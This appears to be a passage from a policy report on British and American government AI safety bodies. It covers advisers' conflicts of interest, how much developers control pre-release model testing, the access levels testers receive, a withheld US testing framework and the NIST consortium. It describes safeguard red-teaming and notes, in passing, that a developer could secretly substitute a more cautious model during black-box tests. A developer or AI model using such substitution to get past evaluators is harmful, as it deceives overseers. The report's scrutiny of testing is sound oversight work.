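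DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* sets out his agreement with the department's top official. He sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera at their June 2023 price, so he gained nothing from any later rise. He also sold his stake in Faculty, although DSIT considered it outside the institute's remit, and gave up any personal gain from Stability AI. He agreed to stay out of procurement decisions involving companies he had invested in, to keep what he learned as chair confidential, and to take no part in Plural's decisions about companies directly within the institute's remit.

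This agreement deals well with financial conflicts of interest. Fixing the price of the shares matters because Hogarth's new job might have raised their value, through a favourable test report or a government contract. The agreement does much less about his position at Plural, which he kept. It required him to disregard what he knew about the most advanced models whenever his partners discussed a start-up that might compete with or depend on those models, and no outsider could check whether he did.

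Matt Clifford, another investor, got looser terms. He organised the Bletchley Park summit for Sunak, sat on the institute's advisory board and wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan for the Labour government. In January 2025 he became the prime minister's adviser on AI, working one day a week. DSIT's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* lists direct holdings in about 40 companies, several of them AI businesses. He had to sell his Faculty shares at no more than their price when he signed. He could keep the rest, but he couldn't make new investments in AI or change the size of his existing AI holdings without permission, and he had to stay out of all public procurement decisions. He also had to stay out of his own firm's investment decisions for ten weeks after leaving.

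DSIT doesn't know how many conflicts these terms were supposed to manage. When someone asked under freedom of information law how many it had identified in Clifford's earlier work on the action plan, it replied that it had no total and pointed to his terms of appointment (DSIT, *Response*, 2024). Its lists of advisers were also unreliable. In December 2025 it told Parliament that Clifford was still the prime minister's adviser, although he had left at the end of July and Leung had replaced him.

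The same list, which Parallel Parliament reproduces, includes Raia Hadsell, a vice-president of research at Google DeepMind and one of the government's three "AI Ambassadors". She is the closest example of someone holding an official post while still employed by an AI developer. The role takes two days a year, which is hardly enough time to shape policy or pass on much expertise.

### The removal of Collin Burns

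Collin Burns had been a researcher at OpenAI and then at Anthropic before the Commerce Department chose him to lead the US center in April 2026. The administration pushed him out after four days because of his ties to Anthropic, according to SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year as Trump’s China AI fight*. MeriTalk, citing The Washington Post, reported that officials asked him to resign after the White House realised where he had worked. Commerce Department officials, however, told Mitchell (2026) that the department had decided to go in another direction while Burns was still completing his entry paperwork (*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher to Direct Federal*).

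Politics explains Burns's loss of the director's job better than a conflict of interest does. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the defense secretary had declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. The only objection given in the reports is his connection to Anthropic, though he had also worked for OpenAI, whose models the center also tests. The ordinary remedy for concerns about favouritism was to keep him out of Anthropic matters for a year. That would have been inconvenient because the center has so few companies to test, but he could have stayed in the job.

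His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science and had no such ties. He left three months later. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a new director within weeks. According to ABC News, it still hadn't done so in November. Burns's removal didn't cause all of this, but it gives any researcher at a company that has fallen out with the White House good reason to turn down a job at the center.

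### Leaving for industry

Anthropic has hired several of the people who built the British and American bodies. Elizabeth Kelly, the US center's first director, came from the Biden White House and, by Reich's account, left voluntarily in early 2025. She then joined Anthropic to run its work on socially beneficial uses of AI. Federal law restricts how former officials may deal with their old agency but mostly leaves them free to choose an employer. The United States doesn't publish official advice on individual moves like hers, so the public can't know what conditions, if any, she received.

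Britain does publish such advice, and the letter about Rishi Sunak is unusually detailed. The former prime minister asked the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), which at the time vetted the outside jobs of former ministers, for advice on becoming a paid, part-time senior adviser to Anthropic. ACOBA's *Business Appointment Application* (2025) found no sign that the job was a reward. Sunak had made no decision specific to Anthropic and had met the company only at group events. But he had founded the UK institute and led the government's work on AI, and ACOBA considered it a reasonable concern that he could give the company unfair access and influence.

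ACOBA therefore told Sunak not to lobby the UK government for Anthropic, start contact with it on the company's behalf or advise on bids for government contracts. He could advise only on strategy, the world economy and geopolitics. Sunak said he would donate his pay to charity, and Anthropic agreed to the conditions in writing. These limits lasted two years from the day he left office in July 2024, so they expired about ten months after ACOBA's letter. The duty not to use privileged information has no end date. ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) had already covered a move by Sunak's former chief of staff, Liam Booth-Smith, to Anthropic's external affairs team.

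Clifford's case went much less smoothly. In early September 2026 he became Anthropic's managing director of international affairs, dealing with governments outside North America. He planned to remain chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk science, some of it in AI. ARIA uses Anthropic's technology under a commercial licence. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in the committee's letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She asked how the government would stop him from passing on commercially valuable information, and whether it considered any conflict too serious to manage by recusal.

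Clifford resigned as ARIA chair three days after the letter. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* reported that a government department had already reviewed the arrangement and approved safeguards, under which he would step back from any ARIA business that posed a conflict. ARIA and Anthropic both said he had played no part in their commercial dealings, and nobody alleged any wrongdoing. Onwurah welcomed the resignation but still wanted to see the assessments, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026). ARIA isn't a safety body, but the safeguards relied on recusal, as do the institute's agreements with its own advisers.

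Tom Brake of the campaign group Unlock Democracy argues that an official who takes detailed knowledge of AI policy to a company can weaken the government's position when it later wants to argue for caution. After a move like Clifford's, the developer has inside knowledge of the government as well as of its own models.

Irving is leaving too, but for a nonprofit he is founding in California to research AI alignment (how to make systems reliably do what people intend). He will continue to advise the institute. So the institute's best-known technical recruit from industry hasn't gone back to a developer, although one case is weak evidence about the hundred or so others on its technical staff.

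### Do future jobs soften officials?

Economists have two opposing theories about officials who hope to work in industry. One is that they go easy on possible employers, and the other is that they work harder because companies and their lawyers place more value on tough, skilful officials. Researchers have tested both theories in fields with far more data than AI.

In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and colleagues followed the careers of 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, who had handled 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. They measured how hard the SEC pressed each case, for instance by the money it recovered and whether it sued the chief executive. On average, lawyers who later joined firms that defend clients against the SEC had pursued their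 cases more aggressively. This supports the view that job prospects lead lawyers to enforce the rules more aggressively, although further tests suggested that in some circumstances lawyers may have been currying favour with prospective employers.

Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found the reverse in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, a study of more than a million decisions by US patent examiners. Examiners who later went to work for a firm that files patent applications had granted roughly 13% to 18% more patents to that firm. They extended much of the same leniency to other likely employers, which isn't explained by firms simply hiring examiners who already liked their work. The agency issued weaker patents as a result, judging by how often later patents cited them.

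*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi, 2014) traced bank supervisors' careers through a large sample of online CVs and found that more of them left for private jobs when enforcement was intense. If banks had been rewarding leniency, departures should have risen when enforcement was lax. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi prefer a "regulatory schooling" explanation, in which strict or complicated rules make people who understand them more valuable to banks. This is also evidence against the softening view, but it is less direct than the SEC study because it compares staff flows with enforcement across states and doesn't measure how individual supervisors treated their future employers.

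Two of the three studies therefore support the sharpening view, while the third, which covers by far the most decisions, supports the softening view. These findings don't have to contradict each other, because the jobs differ. An SEC lawyer litigates in public, where prospective employers can see who is good at it. A patent examiner makes many small decisions that few people notice, and a lenient decision pleases the applicant without harming the examiner.

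The prospect of a company job could make AI testers more thorough or more lenient. It might make them more thorough because breaking a model's safeguards demonstrates a skill that developers pay for. But this incentive works best when other people learn of the result. Much of the UK institute's work is confidential, and the US center has stopped publishing its research. Testers also risk more by annoying a possible employer. An SEC lawyer who annoys one law firm can apply to dozens of others, but a tester who wants to work on the most advanced models has perhaps half a dozen choices, all of them companies whose models the institute tests or would like to test.

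In the banking study, supervisors also left in greater numbers during booms, and the better educated had become especially hard to keep. The AI industry is in an enormous boom, so safety bodies should expect to lose good staff to companies even if the prospect of industry jobs doesn't bias anyone's judgment.

None of this research tests whether officials favour a company they used to work for, which is the more common situation in AI. Burns's critics and Leung's admirers are both guessing about whether that happens.

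### The price of excluding them

A government could refuse to hire anyone who had worked for a leading AI developer. This would remove conflicts of interest that come from loyalty to a former employer or shares still held in it, but staff, including career civil servants and professors, could still hope for a future job at a developer. Under such a rule, the UK institute could not have hired its chief technology officer or its chief scientist.

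The model of a regulator choosing a level of permissiveness between 0 and 1 can roughly illustrate the trade-off between skill and bias. Testers with no industry background who typically misjudge the safe level by 0.2 have, as before, an expected loss of 0.040. Suppose that former company staff misjudge it by only 0.1 but also lean towards permissiveness by 0.1. Their expected loss is 0.1² + 0.1², or 0.020, which is half as large. They remain the better choice until their lean reaches about 0.17. These numbers are invented, and treating lax and strict errors as equally harmful favours the former company staff. Still, a body that is short of skill can reasonably accept a modest bias to get it.

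The calculation also supports excluding a person with industry ties who adds no accuracy, because nothing offsets any bias they bring. An engineer who has trained large models probably adds a good deal of accuracy. A part-time chair or adviser mostly contributes judgment and contacts, which governments can find elsewhere, and the hardest British cases, Hogarth's portfolio and Clifford's two jobs, both involved people of this kind. The institute would lose little talent by setting strict rules on outside interests for those posts, but it would lose a great deal by banning former developer staff from its testing teams.

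## What developers supply and control in pre-release testing

Pre-release testing in Britain and the United States depends on the developer's consent, so the developer has a say at nearly every step, from the first agreement to the decision about what to publish. Outsiders can't follow any single test from start to finish, but the government bodies and the companies have together described most of the steps.

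### The agreement

British testing began with a promise from AI companies. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind agreed to let Rishi Sunak's government test their latest models before release, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). The next month, Sunak announced that the companies had committed to "early or priority access", a phrase the two sides had negotiated without working out what it meant technically.

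Officials then asked for the models' weights, and the companies refused. They had spent millions on protecting the weights from theft, and giving them to one government would have invited requests from others, democratic or not. The government dropped the request once it was clear that a chat interface was enough for its planned tests. Officials privately admitted that they should never have asked, since they believed the institute needed the companies' goodwill more than the weights. Irving told TIME that this kind of relationship was hard to avoid in a purely voluntary regime, but said the institute would ask again, "more intensely", if it needed the weights.

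The US center signed its first agreements in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes access to each company's major new models before and after release, joint research, and feedback from the center on possible safety improvements. In May 2026 the center added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then the Trump administration had renegotiated the earlier partnerships to fit its own AI policy, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The center had also completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. That total seems to include tests after release, so it doesn't show how many models the center tested before release.

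Testers know when a developer refuses their request, but they may never learn of a model that the company doesn't mention, particularly one that it keeps for its own staff.

### The version

A developer usually has several versions of a new model. Training produces a series of snapshots, called checkpoints. A "helpful-only" version has not been trained to refuse dangerous requests. The public version has been, and it usually also has filters that block some questions and answers.

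The UK institute (AISI) wants more than the public version of a model, because when that version refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen, testers can't tell whether it is unable to answer or its safeguards blocked the answer. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before its 2025 name change, AISI asked for the helpful-only version as well as the release version, a way to switch safeguards on and off, and the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further on the testers' own examples). Testers can use the helpful-only version to measure what the model can do, then test how well the safeguards hold in the release version.

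Developers have largely met the first two requests. NIST reported that they frequently give the US center models with reduced or removed safeguards. Anthropic reported in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that it gave both bodies versions ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected. OpenAI gave the UK institute helpful-only models and prototypes of safeguards that it had not made public, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

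Testers who start early enough to influence a release must work on an unfinished model. The developer may train it further, connect it to new tools or change its safeguards before release. For example, the UK institute tested an early checkpoint of Anthropic's Mythos on a simulated attack against a company's network, which it completed in 3 of 10 attempts. It could not complete a second simulation, built around industrial equipment. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint completed the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to prove that the model had improved on the first simulation, because two equally able versions would often differ by that much. But the newer checkpoint was the first model to complete the second simulation, a result that testing only the early checkpoint would have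 missed.

The institute has considered doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, which are available earlier and resemble the one that will go on sale. It calls the required degree of similarity an open scientific problem. Testers depend on the developer to tell them what it changed after the test. They could repeat some tests on the public version, which would reveal a large change in behaviour but might miss smaller changes in dangerous abilities, because that version's safeguards hide some of what the model can do.

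### The interface

Testers generally reach the model over a connection to the developer's own computers. What they can do from there depends on how much the developer opens up. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* breaks access down into three dimensions: access to the model, information about it, and time. In that paper, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) sort the first of these by depth:

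- With **black-box access**, testers send prompts and read the answers. They may also see the model's written reasoning, and the model may be a helpful-only version.
- **Grey-box access** adds some of the internals, such as the probability that the model gives to each possible next word, and lets testers fine-tune the model on their own data.
- **White-box access** opens everything, including the signals passing between the model's artificial neurons, and lets testers retrain the model towards a goal that they choose.

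Each deeper level of access to a model improves the odds of finding a hidden ability. Charnock and colleagues cite experiments on openly published models in which white-box methods uncovered harmful behaviour that prompting had missed. They found no case of outside testers having white-box access to a leading company's closed model.

Testing on the developer's computers also means that its staff could watch. Some researchers feared that a company that saw the British tests could adjust its model to pass them. TIME reported that the companies agreed to keep no logs of the institute's tests and not to ask individual testers to identify themselves. In return, the institute agreed not to type classified information into the models. Its testers ask about a harmless virus, reasoning that a model able to plan advanced experiments on it could do the same for a dangerous one. The US agreements of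 May 2026 allow for testing in classified environments, which should make such substitutes less necessary for the US center.

The no-logging promise is hard to check because the logs would be on machines that only the company controls. The model also runs on those machines, so a tester with black-box access would have trouble detecting whether the company had swapped in a more cautious version. Nobody has accused a developer of doing this for a government test.

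### The number of attempts

Models don't always respond to the same prompt in the same way, so testers have to try many times. If a model does something dangerous in 2% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of never seeing it in n attempts is 0.98ⁿ, which is 36% for 50 attempts and 0.2% for 300. If the behaviour occurs only once in a thousand attempts, testers would miss it about 74% of the time with 300 attempts, and would need roughly 3,000 to bring that down to 5%.

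Developers commonly set rate limits, which cap how much a user can send to a model in a given period. Charnock and colleagues warn that the limits on commercial versions can stop testers from getting statistically meaningful results. The problem is worst for long tasks. The UK institute allowed Mythos up to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) for each attempt at its simulated attacks. Under a hypothetical cap of 10 million tokens an hour, one full-length attempt would take ten hours, 50 would take three weeks of continuous running, and 300 would take four months.

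A limit on tokens can also make the model look weaker than it is. Mythos was still making progress when it reached 100 million tokens, and the institute expected it to do better with more. But testers can see and report a rate limit, unlike a change of version. The institute stated how many attempts it made with Mythos and how long each could run, so readers can judge how much weight to give a failure. For example, a model with a one-in-four chance of success would still fail ten times in a row about 6% of the time.

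Deeper access can partly make up for having fewer attempts. If testers can read the model's probabilities, they may find a 2% chance of a dangerous one-word answer without asking 300 times. This access helps much less with a long attack, in which the model can succeed or fail along many paths.

### The time

Charnock and colleagues report that the UK institute and Apollo Research, an independent testing group, had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. They found no company that had clearly given outsiders more than 20 business days, the minimum that the EU's code of practice for developers treats as appropriate for most evaluations.

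A week is short by the institute's own plans. In *Early lessons*, AISI described three tiers of testing. The lightest is automated and takes one to two weeks, including a few days for the tests themselves and the rest for quality checks and a report. The second adds expert attempts to draw out a model's abilities and takes another week or two. The third is for models that look much more dangerous than their predecessors. It can include trials of whether the model helps real people do a harmful task, and it takes several weeks. With less than a week, the institute would have had to rush the first tier or cut the later ones short.

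Government testers save time by designing the tests, choosing how to score them and drafting the report before the model arrives. This also makes it harder to tailor the conclusions to the results. But testers can't prepare for an ability that nobody expected, and Charnock and colleagues note that those with three weeks or less rarely have time to design a new test or repeat a failed one.

The developer sets the release date, so it also largely controls how long testing can last. Testers who receive a model a week before launch can't tell whether the company finished it that day or a month earlier.

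### Engineers and information

Some of the best results have depended on help from the developer's engineers. From May to August 2025, the UK institute tested the safeguards meant to stop OpenAI's GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent from helping with biological weapons. OpenAI's staff built special configurations for the testers, adjusted these as results came in, and met with the testers about once a week. They also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts, which would otherwise have locked the testers out. Anthropic was in daily contact with both government bodies at critical stages.

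OpenAI also gave the UK institute its internal policy on biological misuse and let it read the reasoning of the models that monitor users. Anthropic shared the design of its safeguards, their known weaknesses and live scores from its filters. The institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both companies gave it non-public tools and safeguard details.

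Nearly all of this information was about safeguards. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reported that the companies had shared training data too, but neither company mentions that in its own account. Charnock and colleagues found no leading developer that appeared to have given outside testers more than an outline of its training data.

Developers can withhold information most easily at this stage, because testers can't tell that a document is missing if they don't know it exists. An engineer might know a prompting method that makes the model much better at a task, or the company might have a worrying result from an internal test. OpenAI once told the research group METR that METR's findings did not contradict its own. This was better than nothing, but METR had to take it on trust. The institute thinks testers and developers should hold regular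 technical discussions before and during a test, covering the safeguards, the company's own results and the best ways to draw out the model's abilities. What testers learn about all three depends on what the engineers choose, or are allowed, to bring up.

### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues combine their three dimensions into access levels AL1, AL2 and AL3. Each level includes everything in the one before.

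| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model** | Black-box, with helpful-only versions, checkpoints and written reasoning | Grey-box, with fine-tuning, word probabilities and the filters' responses | White-box, with all internals and retraining |
| **Information** | Outline of training data, summary of internal test results, details of safeguards | Methods behind the internal tests, settings of the released product | Breakdown of training data, full internal test reports |
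| **Time** | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| **Suited to** | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in ability | Exceptional jumps, or releases that depend on the result |

A single test can fall at different levels on different dimensions. The test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell short of AL1 on time. The work on OpenAI's safeguards lasted months and reached AL2 in some respects, because the institute could see inside the monitoring system. A company that advertises "deep access" could therefore provide it on one dimension but not on another. The dimensions also depend on each other, since extensive internal test reports are of little use to an evaluator who has only four days to read them.

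Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 clearly achievable for the leading companies today. They worked from public documents, so they may have missed access that companies gave in confidence. They also matched their levels to vague phrases in the EU code, such as "state of the art", which others could reasonably read differently. The scheme is most useful as a checklist, because a government body could publish which items it received for each test without revealing anything about the model.

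### Findings and fixes

Testers send their findings to the developer, which decides what to do about them. In July 2025 the US center looked for security holes in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. It found two that could have let a skilled attacker take over the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The center's demonstration attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the problem within one business day.

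The UK institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports during its work on biological safeguards. These led to changes in the product, stricter enforcement or further training of the filters. According to OpenAI, the institute thought the safeguards were substantially stronger by the end. One finding by government testers led Anthropic to redesign its safeguards instead of repairing a single fault.

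These are real improvements, but nearly all the details come from two posts that OpenAI and Anthropic published on the same day, and the companies chose which examples to describe. If either company didn't act on a finding, the public probably wouldn't know, because the UK institute often doesn't disclose whether a company has acted on its results.

### What gets published

The US and UK governments have published some findings. They tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet together before its release in October 2024, and NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* gave results for each area they examined. Other tests stayed secret. The public learned that the UK institute had tested Google's Gemini Ultra before release only when three people told TIME about it. Two of them said the test had found no significant new risks. The institute says it withholds results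 for reasons of security and intellectual property.

Mythos is the best example of quick publication. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026, and the UK's AISI released its findings six days later. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos solved 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking exercises. No model could solve any of these before April 2025. On the simulated network attack, which has 32 steps and would take a human about 20 hours, Mythos completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model completed 16. The simulated networks had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI said it could not tell whether Mythos would succeed against a well-protected target.

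The New York Times reported that security experts widely cited the findings. The findings also matched what Anthropic was saying about its own model, so publishing them did the company little harm.

It isn't clear who would have the final say over a report that a developer disliked. NIST's announcements of the US agreements don't mention a right to publish, or a right for the company to object. Even without a formal veto, a body that needs access to a developer's next model has a reason to be tactful when it reports on the current one.

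### The unpublished US framework

In 2026 the White House began to build a second route for pre-release testing, with a smaller role for the US center. Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but put it off, saying he didn't like "certain aspects". He reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). He signed a narrower version on 2 June. The timing suggests that the industry helped narrow the order, though it doesn't show which parts the callers objected to.

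The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities and design a voluntary framework with developers. The test would include a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models exceed it. Under the framework, a company could ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it, and help choose those partners. The order rules out any compulsory licence or approval.

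Developers keep a good deal of control under these terms. The developer starts the process, and "up to 30 days" sets a maximum but no minimum. Only hacking ability counts towards the threshold, so a model with alarming knowledge of biology but ordinary hacking skills would not meet it. The government, however, sets the threshold and runs the classified test, and developers can't tune their models to it because they haven't seen it.

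The White House said on 3 August that the framework was finished, but it did not release the document, the testing metrics or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The next day, officials reviewed the framework with more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported that only the companies at the meeting would receive the details. Participants were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle those details, so the framework may not have been quite final. The public still had no copy on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

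Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, since publishing them would help developers prepare for them and might also help attackers. Secrecy is harder to justify for the rules on who must be told what, and when. The companies being tested know those rules, but academics and most of the public don't, and five Democratic senators had to write to the White House to ask what standards it was using.

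Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the framework also leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download. Once such a model is released, outsiders can examine it as deeply as they like, so there is less need for special access. But no one can recall it, so testing before release is more valuable than it is for a model on a company's own servers.

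"Voluntary" may not describe the arrangement well. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said that companies would be unable to refuse once the White House decided that a model threatened national security. In June the Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic take two models offline. Later that month OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a few partners at the government's request, and officials approved each partner. The US government can evidently put heavy pressure on a developer when it wants to, while the UK institute has no comparable power.

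### Why developers limit access

Security is the most serious of developers' reasonable grounds for caution. Someone who can fine-tune a model or study its filters learns how to misuse it, and could leak that knowledge. With enough detail about a model's internals, an outsider might reconstruct part of it. Charnock and colleagues reply that testers can use grey-box and some white-box methods through a controlled interface while the weights stay on the developer's machines. They also recommend accounts that expire, confidentiality agreements and secure rooms for reading documents, all of which other industries use. The UK institute already restricts each company's information to a named list of staff and uses code names for the companies and tests.

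These replies are more convincing for grey-box access than for white-box access. No one has tried white-box access on a leading company's closed model, and the technology for providing it securely is still slow and cumbersome.

Trade secrets are also a concern, because testers who work with several developers could unintentionally pass one company's methods to another. A company that doesn't want to describe its training data can instead give testers deeper access to the model, which may let them find dangerous knowledge directly. This only partly replaces documentation. Charnock and colleagues point out that, even with full documentation, some hidden flaws are hard to find without white-box access, and prompting a model won't show how a company chose its data.

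Staff time is also a constraint. The engineers who can support an outside test are often the ones preparing the release, and a 20-day test can delay a product or cover a version that the company has since replaced. A standard procedure and a single contact person would reduce the work, but a delay in a competitive market is still expensive. Earlier access to a proxy model would ease the pressure on both sides, provided that testers could check the final version afterwards.

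The companies' own experience is evidence against the tightest limits on testers' access. Anthropic concluded that deeper access helped government testers find more sophisticated weaknesses, and OpenAI reached much the same view. Both were describing tests of safeguards, which can show a company what to fix and so give it a better product to sell. A finding about the model's capabilities might delay its release, so a developer has less to gain from making capability tests as thorough.

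More access would not have solved all of the government bodies' problems. TIME reported that in January 2025 the UK institute lacked the equipment and specialists to examine a leading model's weights. Irving thought that, with the access the institute then had, some of the experiments needed to rule out a danger could take place only inside the companies.

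## The US consortium of companies and other outside members

The US center signs testing agreements with one developer at a time. NIST, its parent agency, also runs a much larger consortium in which companies, universities, nonprofits and a few government bodies work on ways to measure and test AI. The consortium was originally called the AI Safety Institute Consortium and became the NIST AI Consortium in May 2026. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary who launched it in February 2024, said the institute's work couldn't be "done in a bubble separate from industry", according to PYMNTS's *Over 200 US AI Firms Join Government's Consortium on Safety*.

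Lack of money was probably another reason for the consortium. Rumman Chowdhury, who once led Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, told VentureBeat that the institute was "an unfunded mandate". A consortium let NIST use experts whom other organisations paid.

### Joining and contributing

In its call for members, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), NIST asked each applicant what role it would play and what expertise, products or data it would bring. NIST promised to choose among complete applications first come, first served. It had received more than 600 applications by mid-January 2024, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023), and the consortium launched with just over 200 members. Taking applicants in order made it harder for officials to pick favourites, but it did not balance industry against public-interest groups,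 and it favoured organisations that employ someone to watch for government notices.

Each member signs a cooperative research and development agreement, a standard contract for joint work between a federal laboratory and an outside partner. The laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities, but it can't pay the partner. When the consortium launched, members paid NIST $1,000 a year. NIST expected them to contribute expertise in at least one of 17 fields, from data documentation to economic analysis. They could also supply models, data, infrastructure for projects, or space for workshops and visiting researchers.

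The agreement also settles who owns the results. NIST did not print the terms in the call, but gives its template to qualifying applicants. Under the federal law on such agreements, a partner can normally keep the rights to what its own staff invent, while the government gets a free licence to use the invention for its own purposes. Ownership matters less for guidelines, which NIST publishes free of charge under its own name. Influence over guidelines comes from drafting them, and neither the call nor the FAQs identify who chairs the consortium's groups or writes their papers.

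### Who the members are

NIST (2024) published the founding list, and NIST last updated its list of members on 20 October 2026. Sorted by type, with repeated names removed, they look like this:

| Type of member | February 2024 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 117 (52%) | 97 (52%) |
| Industry associations | 12 (5%) | 12 (6%) |
| Universities and their research centres | 38 (17%) | 41 (22%) |
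| Other nonprofits | 54 (24%) | 35 (19%) |
| Government bodies | 3 (1%) | 2 (1%) |
| **Total** | **224** | **187** |

The sorting is approximate. Hospital groups, for instance, count as nonprofits here, although some of them are very large businesses.

Between these two dates the consortium grew and then shrank. It had more than 290 members in December 2024, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting*. NIST hasn't explained the drop. It required existing members to sign an amended agreement in 2026, so the most likely explanation is that the current list leaves out members that haven't signed.

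Several critics of the industry are no longer on the list, including the Electronic Privacy Information Center, the research institute Data & Society and the technology arm of the AFL-CIO, the main US trade union federation. Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which work on openly published models, are also no longer listed. But neither are Bank of America, the chipmaker AMD, or Stanford and Princeton universities, so the list doesn't show a purge of critics. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, and the National Fair Housing Alliance are still members. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, was not a member at the launch, and TechRepublic's *NIST Establishes AI Safety Consortium* called its absence interesting. It has since joined.

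Companies hold just over half the places, but most of them mainly use AI or build products on top of it rather than develop leading models. They include banks, law firms, arms manufacturers and the tractor maker Deere. A bank that buys a model has good reason to want a reliable test of it, so its interests can be closer to the public's than to the developer's. The largest developers are represented in more than one way. Microsoft is a member, and so are its subsidiary GitHub and the Frontier Model Forum, an association that Microsoft founded with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

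### The five original work areas

In its first year the consortium worked on five subjects: managing the risks of generative AI, synthetic content (images, sound and text made by AI), evaluations, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), and the safety and security of models. Members first met in person in December 2024, at the University of Maryland, and presented some results.

Work on the first subject had produced findings about a voluntary template for organisations to report how they manage risk under NIST's guidance for generative AI. Members had also studied how to evaluate whether a model helps someone misuse chemistry or biology, and drew lessons about measuring the model's abilities, describing the likely attacker and designing the test. A third presentation covered safeguards against misuse of models that companies offer as an online service. NIST's account of the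 meeting presents these as findings and next steps, and doesn't mention a finished standard.

NIST promised in 2023 that the work would be "open and transparent". In May 2026, FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported that the agency hadn't publicly shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. That is a little harsh, since a summary of the December meeting was published, but the summary doesn't show which members argued for what or whose wording NIST accepted.

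### Tracing one document

The best document for tracing members' influence is NIST AI 800-1, voluntary guidelines for preventing the misuse of powerful models. The US center published the first draft in July 2024 and invited public comments.

The Software & Information Industry Association, a consortium member, asked the center to make several changes, including labeling practices as "aspirational" where no technical guidance existed yet and allowing for differences between models, which it thought the draft treated as uniform. Asking for the label was fair, since nobody can reliably measure some of the risks involved, but the label would have given companies an easy excuse to skip the practice.

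The second draft came out in January 2025. NIST said it had revised the draft in response to public comments and added two appendices, one applying the guidelines to chemical and biological misuse and the other to cyberattacks. The chemical and biological appendix appeared about a month after consortium members had presented their lessons on the same subject. Their work may well have contributed to it, but the center was also testing models for these dangers itself and could have written the appendix without them.

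An organisation outside the consortium had at least as much visible success. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group on neither membership list, welcomed expanded guidance for the different companies in the AI supply chain in its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025). It said that several changes, including more detail on timing, matched its earlier feedback. Some of these changes may also have pleased SIIA, because guidance that separates the companies in a supply chain is less uniform.

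Consortium members also submitted public comments on the guidelines. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a nonprofit research group in the consortium, sent written comments on the first draft (Schuett, Williams and colleagues, in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*), and CDT (2025) did the same for the second, so membership evidently didn't make public comment unnecessary. The documents show that outside input changed the guidelines, but not that any particular change came from a consortium member. NIST could settle the question by publishing each comment with its reply, as Peru's regulators do.

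### Scale AI as an outside evaluator

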